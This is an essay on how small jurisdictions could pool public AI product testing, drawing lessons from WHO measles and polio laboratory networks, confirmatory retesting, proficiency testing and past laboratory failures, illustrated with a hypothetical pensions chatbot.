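# Shared public testing of AI for small jurisdictions, modeled on reference laboratory networks

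## What reference laboratories do, and why small jurisdictions might want one for AI

A reference laboratory confirms other laboratories' difficult results, sets testing methods, and supplies test materials and training. Public health services have relied on such laboratories for decades, since few countries can keep a specialist for every rare infection. Governments that want to know whether an AI product is fit for use face a similar shortage of specialists. Only a few run an AI institute, meaning a public body that tests advanced AI, whatever its official name (such as safety institute, security institute or centre for standards). Small jurisdictions, meaning countries, territories or states without the budget and staff for a full AI testing institute of their own, are unlikely to join them. Shared public testing would let several small jurisdictions use one competent tester, roughly as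 a small country's hospital laboratory uses a larger laboratory abroad.

### Two technical staff and eight weeks

In an invented but ordinary case, a country of 400,000 people wants a chatbot on its social insurance office's website to answer questions about pensions and child benefit in the national language. A local firm has built one on a large American model. The firm gives the regulator a page of benchmark scores, nearly all from tests in English. The regulator has two technical staff, who also handle data protection complaints, and eight weeks to decide whether to approve the chatbot.

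The scores are some evidence, but the firm picked them, and they describe the American model, not the chatbot that pensioners will use. The two staff need an assessment by people competent enough to notice when a test has gone wrong, which can be difficult. A chatbot can score badly because the testing software cut its answers short, or well because the scoring rule accepted any reply with the right number in it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten AI institutes, has agreed on some principles for evaluations, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in February 2026 in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these principles, evaluators should check the quality of their results even when resources are short, for example by reading transcripts, and should report their methods fully enough for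 others to replicate the work. The regulator needs repeatable tests because the firm will update the chatbot, perhaps within weeks, and somebody will have to run the same test again.

It also matters who does the testing. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count an evaluation as independent when the evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and model access. They add that evaluators need the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts. By that standard, an honest regulator with nobody to run the test also falls short. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, a company must not own or govern its evaluator,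 have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. The signatories had the largest AI developers in mind, but the rules fit the chatbot firm just as well.

Imported tests also often fail to fit local use. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI that draws on interviews with 20 practitioners, gives the example of BBQ, an English-language test for social bias that has no category for caste. To make a usable Indian version, local evaluators reviewed the question templates by hand, asked annotators whether each one made sense in India, machine-translated them into seven languages, paid human translators to check the translations, and devised new metrics, all before running the first experiment.

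Work like that can take months, and an assessment that arrives after the office has signed the contract is not much use. So the regulator will have to give up some relevance or some speed. In AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's AI institute, INESIA, sensibly advises working out which results would change the decision, starting with light tests, and going deeper only where those find something. For the chatbot, a light test might use 200 real questions from the office's phone line, with two experienced caseworkers marking the answers. This would miss many problems, but it would probably catch a chatbot that gets the retirement age wrong.

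### What goes into an AI evaluation, and what it costs

An evaluation needs access to the model, test items, elicitation, scoring and computing power, and these differ a good deal in price.

Access can mean sending questions and reading the answers, or it can extend to the model's internal workings. When testing for dangerous capabilities, it helps to have access before release, which few governments can arrange. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the UK institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for testing before deployment, and credits its hiring of well-known researchers with helping to win the companies' trust. A country of 400,000 people has little chance of getting the same terms, but it does not need them to test a benefits chatbot, because the underlying model is already on the market. It needs access to the whole product: the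 model, the firm's instructions to it, the documents it consults, and any filters. The Network's members agree that evaluators should test whole systems like this one, but have not settled how.

Test items are the questions or tasks, along with some idea of what a good answer looks like. People who know the setting have to write them, or at least check them. Dias reports that when the Indian group Tattle Civic Tech wanted Hindi test prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes, it brought together social workers, journalists, researchers and members of affected communities, who produced more than 1,000.

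Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do, and how much to use depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack should push it to its best performance. For the pensions chatbot, ordinary use matters more, including misspelled questions and questions that leave out the one fact the answer depends on. Evaluators can score answers with fixed rules, human markers or a second AI model acting as judge. A judge model is the cheap option for long answers, but in joint tests by the Network's members, such judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a small language community may have to pay human markers.

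Computing costs vary so widely that an average would mislead. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) put 16,564 queries to eight models for $5.35, in a little over nine hours on consumer hardware, using short exchanges and mostly small models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a study of how to make test scenarios look more like real use, spent about $200,000 on fees to model providers. Its experiments generated long simulated interactions and used further model calls to judge how realistic they were. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of running one standard programming test had stayed roughly flat but had reached thousands of dollars on some models, and that tests of AI agents were becoming too expensive for independent and academic groups.

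The chatbot would be among the cheaper systems to test. Even at a hundred times the price per query in *The Paradox of Robustness*, 5,000 questions would cost about $160. Running a large open model on its own machines would cost the regulator more. Dias puts the usual minimum for medium to large models at four to eight high-end graphics processors, and quotes cloud rental at $500 to $64,000 a month.

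The regulator mainly lacks people who know how to design and debug an evaluation, working software, agreements with developers, and a stock of test items. The cost of these stays the same whether it tests one chatbot or forty. Some of the software is free, including Inspect from the UK institute and Project Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, but staff must be paid. Dias gives 2025 allocations of $82 million for the US institute, $65 million for the UK's, $51 million for the EU's and $36.5 million for Canada's. Canada's allocation, the smallest of these, is less than a dollar per Canadian, but the same amount would be about $91 per resident in the country with the chatbot.

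This economic case for pooling is strong for expertise, software and access agreements, which many countries can share, but much weaker for test items. A set of questions about one country's pension law in that country's language is also a fixed cost, but no other country needs that set. Countries that share a language can split part of the cost of test items, but each must pay the rest itself, however good the network.

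### Testing a product, testing a tester, accrediting a tester

Laboratories have had a long time to work out how one country can trust another's results, and four of their terms are useful here. When a hospital laboratory in a small country can't identify a sample, it can send part of it to a reference laboratory abroad, which confirms or corrects the finding and may also advise on the method. To check the hospital laboratory's routine work, an organizer runs a proficiency test: it sends the same samples to many laboratories, without telling them what the samples contain, and scores their answers. Accreditation is formal recognition by an independent body that a laboratory is competent to do specified tests. Mutual recognition is an agreement under which bodies in different countries accept each other's accreditations or results, so that a laboratory does not have to prove its competence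 again in each country.

Discussions of AI often use words like "assurance" for testing a product, testing a tester and accrediting a tester, and confusing the three can do harm. Putting pension questions to the chatbot tests a product, and the result applies only to that version of the chatbot and those questions. Testing a tester means giving an evaluation team a model with flaws the organizer already knows about and seeing whether the team finds them. The regulator learns nothing about the chatbot from the team's good score. Accrediting a tester means inspecting an organization's staff, procedures, records and handling of mistakes, but a well-run organization can still get a particular answer wrong. The regulator would like all three, and should be wary of a vendor who offers one in place of another. For example, a vendor could truthfully say that an accredited laboratory tested its chatbot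 even if the chatbot failed the test.

The term "certification" adds to the confusion. Dias uses it to mean attesting that an AI product or a professional meets defined requirements, whereas accreditation concerns the competence of the assessing organization. Dias also reports that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to work on AI at all.

### Who tests AI for governments now

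The International Network is the closest existing thing to a club of public testers. Its ten members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. The idea dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy also signed the founding statement there, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but neither became a member in its own right, and Kenya was added. The Network began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

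The Network still had the same ten members at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's account. The United States has stayed active under the new name, and its standards agency, NIST, published the members' agreed practices in early 2026 in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Germany may join next. It decided in June 2026 to set up an institute, and *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that joint statements with Britain and France point towards membership. The institute is starting as a "virtual" one, with a nucleus at two existing agencies. Since even Germany is starting with borrowed capacity, a country of 400,000 can hardly be expected to build an institute from scratch.

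Population is an imperfect measure, though. Singapore has only about six million people but has led joint tests for the whole Network. It has money, technical staff and a government that decided early to commit both to AI testing. Kenya is the only member that Dias counts as a developing country. Even among larger states, testing seems to be the weak spot, because setting up an office is easier than staffing it with people who can run tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions and organization but weaker in technical safety and evaluation.

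Non-members benefit from the Network's work mainly by reading about it. The Network has run joint testing exercises, agreed on principles and, in 2026, produced its first guidance document for outside evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, comparability, elicitation and debugging. The two staff could learn a lot from it, but the Network has not announced a service that would test their chatbot and report the result.

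### Proposals to pool capacity

Just before the November 2024 meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) argued that it might be wasteful for every country to create its own institute just to join the Network. The paper, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mentioned regional institutes as an alternative, but mainly suggested tiered membership to bring more countries in. Core members, countries with an established institute, would vote, lead working groups, see all shared resources and help keep the Network running. Associate members, whose government work on AI safety is still young, would join working groups and get selected resources, but could not vote. Observers, including other countries, companies and universities, would take part in particular projects. Joint funding could help members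 that lack resources take part in the working groups.

A small jurisdiction would join as an associate or an observer, and would get documents, contacts and a seat in some meetings. None of the rights that Adan, Guest and Araujo list would entitle an associate to have a product tested, and testing is what a hospital laboratory most wants from a reference laboratory. The tiers are designed for a committee. They could be a step towards a testing service, but somebody would still have to build that service.

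*Safer together*, a 2024 article by staff of the think tank The Future Society, comes closer to the laboratory model. It suggests that institutes specialize and recognize each other's safety evaluations, so that a model tested by one would gain credibility with all. It also warns that institutes that depend on partners in critical areas could be in serious trouble if a political shift or diplomatic quarrel ended the cooperation. A jurisdiction with no capacity of its own would be even more exposed than the institutes the article considers, which have some.

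Dias starts instead with what developing countries lack. Richer countries could second experts, share tools and provide cloud computing, while developing countries could pool datasets and computing power among themselves. Dias finds regional cooperation especially promising because neighbours are nearby and tend to share cultural and social values. A UN fund for AI, still being set up when Dias wrote, could pay for some of this. Dias also wants a Global Multistakeholder AI Assurance Network, open to developers and assurance practitioners as well as governments, because existing groups include so few members from poorer countries. Dias's proposal is broader than the tiered plan and pays more attention to local relevance, but it is vaguer about who would run a test for whom and who would be responsible for a wrong result.

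Reference laboratories have answers to those questions, but their methods developed around physical samples. A technician can divide a blood sample, post half of it abroad and keep the rest to retest. The chatbot runs on a company's servers, and the company can change it overnight. The most realistic test material is citizens' own conversations with it, which may not be allowed to leave the country. Dias describes a Kenyan research organization that had to adopt costly technical workarounds to test AI within data protection law. A hospital laboratory also sends its hard samples abroad because the people there know more. Foreign experts know more about testing chatbots too, but when the chatbot uses a small national language, the two staff at home know more about what a right answer is. So which parts of the laboratory model carry over to AI?

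## How laboratory networks divide work between countries

Nearly every country uses the Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network, and very few could do all of its work alone. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates it. National laboratories test patients' samples. Regional reference laboratories check the national ones and take their harder cases. Global specialized laboratories develop methods, set up quality checks and train staff. Some large countries have added laboratories in their provinces.

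### One child's blood sample

Suppose a nurse takes blood from a child with a fever and a rash, in a country that has had no measles outbreak for years. The national laboratory tests the blood for IgM, an antibody the body makes early in an infection, using a commercial kit whose quality the network monitors. If it finds no sign of measles, it tests the same blood for rubella, which causes a similar rash. WHO wants laboratories to report at least 80% of results within four days of receiving the sample. The laboratory reports the result to the national immunization programme, and the case usually ends there.

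A positive result needs further testing, because when a disease is very rare, even a good test can produce more false positives than true ones. The national laboratory may therefore send some of the blood to its regional reference laboratory. A technician there measures how tightly a second antibody, IgG, binds to the virus. Weak binding suggests a recent infection or vaccination, and strong binding suggests an older one. Laboratories have found this useful for ruling out rubella after a false positive.

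Diagnosis is harder if the child had a measles vaccination two weeks earlier, because the vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can cause a rash. To tell a vaccine rash from measles, a laboratory generally has to sequence the virus, usually a stretch of 450 letters in one gene, though some countries are introducing a quicker test that detects the vaccine virus. Some national laboratories can do the sequencing, and others have to send the sample to another laboratory. The sequence goes into a WHO database, where it may match a virus from an outbreak abroad.

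The regional laboratory reports back to the national one, which tells the country's immunization programme. The programme, rather than anyone abroad, decides whether to vaccinate the rest of the child's school. The three global specialized laboratories, in the United States, Britain and Japan, can also take difficult samples, but this one may well never reach them. The national laboratory needs them more for its written protocol and for training the staff who follow it.

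WHO modeled this arrangement on the polio laboratory network. Countries in the Americas began building one in 1986, and by the mid-1990s the global network had 67 national, 14 regional and six specialized laboratories, according to *Status of the Global Laboratory Network for Poliomyelitis Eradication, 1994-1996*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). National laboratories tested stool samples from children with sudden paralysis for poliovirus. Regional laboratories confirmed the results and determined whether the virus was wild or came from a vaccine. Specialized laboratories supplied reference materials, ran workshops and sequenced the most important viruses.

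The national laboratories had the easiest question, which was whether a sample contained any poliovirus. If it did, they sent the virus on, so it mattered less if they could not say which types they had found. In blind tests from 1994 to 1996, they detected poliovirus in 92% of the samples that contained it, but got the full answer for only 66% of samples. A newcomer to AI testing would probably also do best with a question of this kind, such as whether a chatbot's answer looks wrong enough to show to someone else.

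The measles network had 88 laboratories when it held its first global meeting in 2001, of which 78 were national, seven regional and three global. It has since grown to 762, which ran more than 600,000 antibody tests in 2023. Much of the growth was within large countries, and China alone has set up 371 provincial and prefectural laboratories. There are now 16 regional reference laboratories, but still three global ones. One of Europe's three regional laboratories is in Luxembourg, which has about 700,000 people. So a small country can test samples for others if it picks a specialty and maintains it.

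### Where very small countries send their samples

A laboratory must test enough samples to stay proficient. Mulders (2021), in *12.6 Process of WHO assessment and accreditation*, a chapter of WHO's measles laboratory manual, gives the minimum as 50 blood samples a year. WHO also expects each country to find and rule out at least two suspected cases per 100,000 people a year, as evidence that it is looking for measles. For a country of 400,000, that means eight cases a year. At the same rate, a country would need 2.5 million people to supply 50 samples. Many very small countries share a laboratory, but some, including Iceland and the Maldives, have their own national measles laboratory and can test more suspected cases than WHO's minimum rate requires.

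Small Caribbean countries share the laboratory of the Caribbean Public Health Agency in Trinidad, which is the measles network's sub-regional reference laboratory. The agency also runs a wider laboratory network. Laboratory directors and officials from 21 of its member states met in Guyana in July 2025. Kaieteur News (2025), relaying the agency's press release, reported that they discussed formalizing sample referral and making transport safe. Sharing a laboratory had evidently not settled which samples each country should send where, or how. The participants also agreed to have every laboratory fill in the same self-evaluation checklist within three months, and to look into buying supplies together.

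The Pacific has no single equivalent. Island laboratories send samples to larger ones in Fiji, New Caledonia, French Polynesia, Australia, Guam and Hawaii, depending on the disease and available flights. Their network, LabNet, publishes a catalogue of the tests each country can do and those the reference laboratories offer. Twelve countries and territories attended its October 2024 meeting, from Papua New Guinea to Niue, which has fewer than 2,000 people. The minutes, published in the Pacific Community's *8th Pacific Public Health Surveillance Network (PPHSN) LabNet Meeting* (2024), describe the network's problems unusually openly.

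Countries differ in how much of the laboratory work they do themselves. Solomon Islands can do rapid tests, detect the dengue virus's genetic material and identify which of the four types it is. It did 166 of these typing tests in 2023, although it was short of rapid kits and had no computer system for reporting results. Fiji can sequence whole genomes, but specialists in Melbourne analyse the data, which saves the time and cost of shipping the samples. For mpox, South Pacific countries could send swabs to Melbourne and North Pacific countries could send them to Guam or Hawaii. They had to contact the receiving laboratory first, or it might reject and destroy the swabs. Samoa was about to become the first island country to test for mpox itself, because it was hosting the Commonwealth's leaders.

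Transport was the weak point. A WHO consultant interviewed laboratory, courier and airline staff in Samoa about why samples took so long to reach reference laboratories during a dengue outbreak. Samples for Fiji had to go through New Zealand, which is much farther away, because every courier in Samoa could use only Air New Zealand. The airport had no fridge. Referral was nobody's main job at the laboratory, so staff had to fit packing around other work and the airlines' cut-off times, and the laboratory was late paying its invoices. Some tests need the sample within 24 hours of collection, and according to the Pacific Community, the delays compromised the testing. WHO's four-day target does not cover these delays, because the four days start when a laboratory receives the sample.

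The consultant also advised Samoa to check its own test results before choosing which samples to send, because samples with very little virus are no use for sequencing and those that show only antibodies are no use for typing. So even a country that sends all its difficult work away needs someone who knows enough to choose the right samples.

Reference laboratories can also make a case more confusing, at least for a while. In mid-2022 and early 2023, Fiji's public health laboratory sent samples that had tested positive for a dengue protein to the Institut Pasteur in New Caledonia to find out which type of dengue it was. The institute found no dengue, Zika or chikungunya. Fiji repeated its tests and ran more with materials from a laboratory in Tahiti. Samples that had tested positive in Samoa tested negative in Fiji, which sent them on to Melbourne. The laboratories in Tahiti and Melbourne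 found no dengue. Fiji did find leptospirosis, a bacterial disease, in one of the Samoan samples and a common respiratory virus in another, so those two patients probably never had dengue.

The cheap local kits are a plausible cause. In a separate trial of a quality scheme at 12 clinics and laboratories in Samoa, two popular rapid kits performed so badly that the country changed its testing procedure. A health worker with only one brand of kit and no way to check its results could not have detected the problem.

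### Testing 50 samples twice

To keep full accreditation in the measles network, a national laboratory must send 10% of the samples it has tested, and at least 50 a year, to its regional reference laboratory for a confirmatory retest. The two laboratories' results must agree for at least 90% of these samples. A national laboratory that falls short, or sends nothing, can drop to provisional status until it complies again. Mulders treats a poor accreditation result mainly as a reason to help the laboratory.

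The minimum of 50 applies to any laboratory that tests fewer than 500 samples a year. A laboratory that tests only 50 has to send them all to be retested, so a very small country with its own laboratory pays to have every test done twice.

Fifty is not many to judge a laboratory by. Suppose the two agree on 45 samples, exactly the required 90%. If the 50 are a random selection, the true rate of agreement could still be some way from 90%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range as

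(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed agreement (0.90), n is the number of samples (50), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This works out at (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or about 79% to 96%. In other words, a laboratory that disagrees with the reference laboratory one time in five could get this result, and so could one that disagrees only one time in 25.

With 50 random samples, a laboratory whose true agreement is 95% passes in about 96 years out of 100. A laboratory at 90%, which exactly meets the standard, passes only 62% of the time, so it fails more than one year in three through bad luck. At 85% a laboratory passes 22% of the time, and at 80% only 5%. A retest of this size is therefore good at detecting a laboratory that has gone badly wrong, but not at distinguishing an adequate laboratory from a slightly inadequate one. The retest is fairer to a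 large laboratory that sends 500 samples, because 450 agreements out of 500 narrow the range for its true agreement to about 87% to 92%.

The bigger problem, I think most statisticians would say, is that a single agreement rate hides which way the errors run.

Where measles has nearly disappeared, most samples are negative. If only five of 50 samples are positive, a laboratory that reported every sample as negative would still get 45 right and pass.

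*Estrogen and progesterone receptor testing in breast carcinoma* reports a comparison from Brazil in which a reference laboratory retested 500 tumours that 146 local laboratories had already tested. Estrogen receptors are proteins in some breast tumours that indicate whether hormone-blocking drugs are likely to help. The reference laboratory agreed with the local estrogen result for 89.4% of the tumours. But the local laboratories had missed the receptor in 8.7% of the tumours that had it, and had reported it in 15.5% of those that did not. These percentages correspond to 31 women who might have gone without a useful drug and 22 who might have taken one without benefit. The agreement rate does not distinguish between these two errors. The study also reports a kappa of 0.744. Kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement scores 1 and a laboratory that called every tumour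 negative would score 0.

Agreement does not prove that either laboratory is right, because two laboratories with the same faulty kit will agree on the wrong answer. If the national laboratory chooses which samples to send, it can choose easy ones. A sample that spoils in a hot cargo shed can cause a disagreement even when the original result was correct. Retesting also happens after the original result has been issued, so patients may have been living with a wrong result for months before anyone notices.

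### A small laboratory that nobody checked

Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province of about half a million people, had no working check of this kind on one of its most important cancer tests. Its main laboratory, in St. John's, tested breast tumours for hormone receptors. In May 2005 a retest reversed one patient's result. The health authority then sent samples that had tested negative between 1997 and 2005 to Mount Sinai Hospital in Toronto. Of 763 samples from living patients, 317 (42%) were positive. CTV News reported that at least 36 patients with wrong results had died, though nobody knew how many had died of cancer or whether other treatment would have helped.

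Trish Wegrynowski, a laboratory consultant from Ontario, inspected the laboratory in September 2005 and again six months later. Wegrynowski (2006), in *Quality Reassessment Review of the Immunohistochemistry Laboratory*, attributed the unreliable results partly to inconsistent methods and the absence of any written operating procedures. On the second visit, the refrigerator for the antibodies still had no thermometer. Every patient's slide carried a piece of control tissue that was supposed to stain, and if it did not, the test had failed. This control can expose false negatives, but staff were not checking it each day. By then, however, the laboratory had joined two external quality schemes, one American and one British.

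Justice Margaret Cameron, who led the judicial inquiry, reported in March 2009 that the laboratory had almost no quality control and that oversight had failed at every level. Even a crude retest would have caught the problem. If the error rate was similar each year, sending 50 negative results to Toronto would have produced about 21 disagreements, compared with the five a measles laboratory is allowed.

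Small size was only part of the problem. A consultant's report found 80% turnover in St. John's between 1996 and 2005, and pathologists there complained of low pay. But pathologists in Quebec, a far larger province, later found that 15% to 20% of hormone receptor tests there were flawed.

Cameron made 60 recommendations, including laboratory licences, compulsory accreditation and regular proficiency tests. A year later, the province had finished or nearly finished 39 of them, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Significant Progress Made on Cameron Report Recommendations* (2010). The health authority had hired a Toronto hospital group for specialist services and had not yet resumed receptor testing itself. Cameron also wanted pathologists who work alone to have colleagues to consult, and the province was planning a system for sharing slide images with Ontario and Manitoba.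 The two technical staff in the chatbot country could benefit from a similar arrangement.

### A central laboratory with no substitute

In February 2020, a fault at the centre of the United States' laboratory network delayed testing across the country just as the coronavirus was spreading. CDC had begun work on a test in mid-January and started sending kits to public health laboratories in February. Within days, some laboratories could not get the kit to work properly. CDC had a working version out by late February, less than two months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Until then, laboratories without a working kit had to send samples to CDC in Atlanta.

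An internal CDC analysis found that a flaw in the COVID-19 test kit's design and contamination during production together led to false positives (Medical Xpress, 2023). The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit, *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), examined how the agency had organized the work. One laboratory developed most of the kit, planned its production, checked its quality and prepared the paperwork for the regulator. A second made the key chemicals, and a third packed the kits and returned them to the first for checking. The people who had designed the kit therefore also had to decide whether it was good enough, with few staff and while the whole country waited for tests.

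The auditors found that this lead laboratory had no written policies for developing a test kit, and that CDC had no quality management system covering all its laboratories. One of their recommendations, reproduced in AI Analytics' *HHSOIG* (2023), was that CDC separate duties so that no group checks its own work. CDC neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, but listed changes it had made or was planning.

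The public health laboratories found the fault quickly because they tried the kit before using it on patients, which is a reason to keep some skill outside a network's central laboratories. But finding the fault did not give them another test. The measles network has a similar weakness, since CDC is one of its three global laboratories, serves as a regional reference laboratory for the Americas, and provides much of the network's money.

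### Which AI tests belong where

An AI testing network could use the same three levels, though the regional level might group countries by language or legal tradition instead of geography. The table shows one possible division of work.

| Task | Best place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the product is for and which mistakes matter | Local | The regulator has to answer for the decision |
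| Writing questions and marking answers in the national language | Local | Outsiders may not know what a right answer is |
| Collecting incident reports | Local, with a shared register | Users complain at home, but the same fault may appear abroad |
| Running tests and finding faults in them | Regional | A few skilled people can do this for many products |
| Repeating some local tests | Regional | Local staff should not be the only check on their own work |
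| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Central | The experts are scarce, and the findings apply in many countries |
| Building test tools and running secure computers | Central | The cost is high and hardly depends on the number of users |

For the pensions chatbot, the insurance office's caseworkers would write the questions and mark the answers. One of the regulator's two technical staff would be responsible for sending work to the regional laboratory and chasing the results, the job nobody had in Samoa. The regional laboratory would run the questions, check that the software was not cutting answers short, and advise on anything odd. Somebody would need to be able to tell a strange result from an ordinary one, but the regulator would not need to know how to build an evaluation from scratch.

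Incident reports would work a little like measles sequences. Suppose the chatbot overlooks an exception in a long document and wrongly tells a widow that she has lost her pension. The office should record her question, the answer, the date and the version of the product. The fault may lie in the local firm's instructions, in which case it doesn't affect other countries. But if three other countries have reported the same kind of mistake from products built on the same model, the model is the likely cause. A small country working alone could take years to see enough cases to notice the pattern.

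Dangerous capability tests are the clearest case for central work. Whether a model can help somebody break into a computer network hardly depends on which country runs the test, and a country of 400,000 people would gain little by repeating a larger AI institute's tests. The one exception is language, because a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but comply in a smaller language. The central testers would still need help from people who speak that language.

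Marking is harder to assign. A regional laboratory could repeat a share of the caseworkers' marking, as regional measles laboratories repeat blood tests, but it may have no staff who read the language. The second markers would then have to come from another office in the same country, or from a neighbour that shares the language. The 90% rule would also be misleading here. If the chatbot gets 6% of questions wrong, a careless marker who passes every answer will agree with a careful one 94% of the time. It would be better to re-mark the answers on which the caseworkers and an AI judge disagree, plus a random selection of the rest. Even an AI judge that is weak in the language may be good enough to help select answers this way.

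The regional laboratory can check the marking by marking the saved answers again, but to check the set-up it has to ask the chatbot the questions again. A chatbot may answer the same question differently an hour later, so a different score could be due to chance, an update by the firm or a mistake in one of the two set-ups. Both laboratories therefore need to save every answer and record the chatbot's version and settings.

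Material for AI testing is easier to transport than laboratory samples. Text needs no refrigeration or connecting flights, although privacy law may still prevent it from leaving the country. Fiji's arrangement with Melbourne suggests that countries could partly avoid this problem by keeping sensitive material where it is and sending out only the data that specialists need.

Shared tools carry the same risk as shared test kits. If a central institute releases a new version of its testing software with a scoring fault, every country that installs it could get the same wrong result, and a retest with the same software would confirm it. The regulator could protect itself with little work by keeping 30 or so answers that caseworkers have already marked, some right and some plainly wrong, and running them through each new version before using it. It would also help to keep the old version until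 the new one has passed.

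## Proficiency testing: checking laboratories with known samples

The regulator's 30 marked answers can expose a fault in new software because somebody already knows which of them are right. Proficiency tests check laboratories in much the same way. An organizer sends out samples whose contents it knows, or has good reason to think it knows, so it can tell which laboratories are wrong, whereas a confirmatory retest shows only whether two laboratories agree.

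### From a Pennsylvania survey to federal law

In 1946 the pathologist William Sunderman and colleagues in Pennsylvania set out to measure how accurately the state's laboratories made some common chemical measurements, such as glucose. Belk and Sunderman published the results in 1947, which showed that the measurements were not very accurate. According to *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*, only 35% of the results were satisfactory, around 50% were unsatisfactory and about 15% were gross errors. The same source says the survey covered around 60 laboratories and nine substances, but Eckfeldt's talk about the College of American Pathologists' testing programme, *Proficiency Testing Schemes and Traceability*, gives 59 laboratories and seven substances.

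In November 1947, a committee of the College proposed a national survey for up to about 200 laboratories. By 1949 the College was mailing samples to 650 laboratories, and about 500 returned results, according to *Seventy-five years of service*. The samples were solutions of glucose, urea, chloride, calcium and cholesterol, each at two concentrations. Participation was voluntary, and laboratories that did badly could ignore their results.

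Congress made proficiency testing compulsory in two steps. The Clinical Laboratories Improvement Act of 1967 applied mainly to laboratories that took samples across state lines, so it left many out. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards put the number of U.S. clinical laboratories at 15,000 or more, some under little or no control. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 replaced the old act and covered medical laboratories throughout the United States, according to *Emergence and evolution of standardization systems in medical biology laboratories*. Detailed rules followed in 1992.

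*Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024), a brochure from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, explains the present rules. An approved organizer usually sends samples three times a year, five for each test. Simple low-risk tests are exempt. The usual pass mark is 80%, or four samples out of five. A laboratory that fails the same test in two rounds out of three may only need extra training the first time, but if this happens again, the laboratory can lose the right to perform the test. It must then pass two rounds in a row to regain that right.

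With only five samples per round, the American scheme should catch a terrible laboratory within a year, but a mediocre one could last for several. Suppose a laboratory gets each sample wrong one time in five, and its errors are independent. Its chance of passing a round is 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 74%, and its chance of failing at least two of the year's three rounds is only about 17%. A laboratory that gets each sample wrong half the time has a 91% chance of failing at least two.

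It is hard to show that compulsory testing made laboratories better. In another 1973 report, the National Bureau of Standards analysed two years of test results under the 1967 act and found no meaningful change in overall performance. Rej (1995), in *Performance in Proficiency Testing*, describes a much faster effect in New York State after it added two hormones to its programme. In the four months between the first and second rounds, the number of laboratories failing on one hormone fell from 19 to six, and on the other from ten to one. Some laboratories had become better at the measurement, and others had stopped offering it. Patients benefit when a laboratory improves, but when one stops testing they benefit only if another can do the work, and a small country may not have one. As Eckfeldt says, accuracy has improved hugely over half a century, though better instruments and methods must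 account for much of the gain.

### One round of the polio network's test

Polio laboratories have to distinguish wild poliovirus from the weakened strains in oral vaccine and from vaccine strains that have mutated and may have become dangerous again. CDC tests this ability every year. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of External Molecular Proficiency Testing* (Gerloff and Burns, 2024) describes the 2021 and 2022 rounds.

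CDC began with 16 harmless preparations of RNA, the virus's genetic material. Some represented a single poliovirus, some represented a mixture, and others contained no poliovirus. Before sending any out, CDC ran each freeze-dried preparation through each of its tests three times and tried the samples on several of the machines the laboratories use. A partner organization packed the samples in sets of ten, labeled Unknown A to Unknown J. The set had five versions, each with its own random selection and order, and nothing on the box showed which version was inside. If two laboratories compared results, their Unknown C samples would probably be different.

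Each laboratory tested its ten samples with the CDC kit it uses for real samples. It had to recognize which results called for a follow-up test for mutated vaccine virus. The laboratory sent CDC its answers, the raw files from its machine, and a form with details such as the kit's lot number and expiry date. An expert at CDC reviewed the raw files as well as the answers. Reviewing the files takes time, but it can reveal correct answers that the laboratory's data do not support and help find the cause of wrong ones.

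Every laboratory started with 100 points and needed 90 to pass. It lost 15 points for missing a wild or mutated virus, so one such mistake meant failure. It lost ten for missing a vaccine strain that was alone in its sample, and five for missing one in a mixture. It also lost ten if it did not notice that a control had failed, and five for each week that it was late after the first seven days. A laboratory could therefore identify all ten samples correctly and still fail by being three weeks late, which makes sense for a network that has to stop outbreaks.

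CDC invited 123 laboratories in 2021, and 118 submitted results. Of these, 105 passed at the first attempt and 13 failed. In 2022 it invited 129 and received results from 127, of which 118 passed and nine failed. Gerloff and Burns calculate pass rates of 86% and 91.5% from the number of laboratories invited. Among laboratories that submitted results, the rates are 89% and 93%. Most laboratories that passed had a perfect score.

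The laboratories that failed had to find out why, with help from CDC and the network's regional coordinators, and most then received a second set of samples. Eight passed on the second attempt in 2021 and seven in 2022. Some practised first on "virtual" panels, interpreting raw data files without doing any laboratory work. New laboratories had to pass a practice panel before joining the 2022 round.

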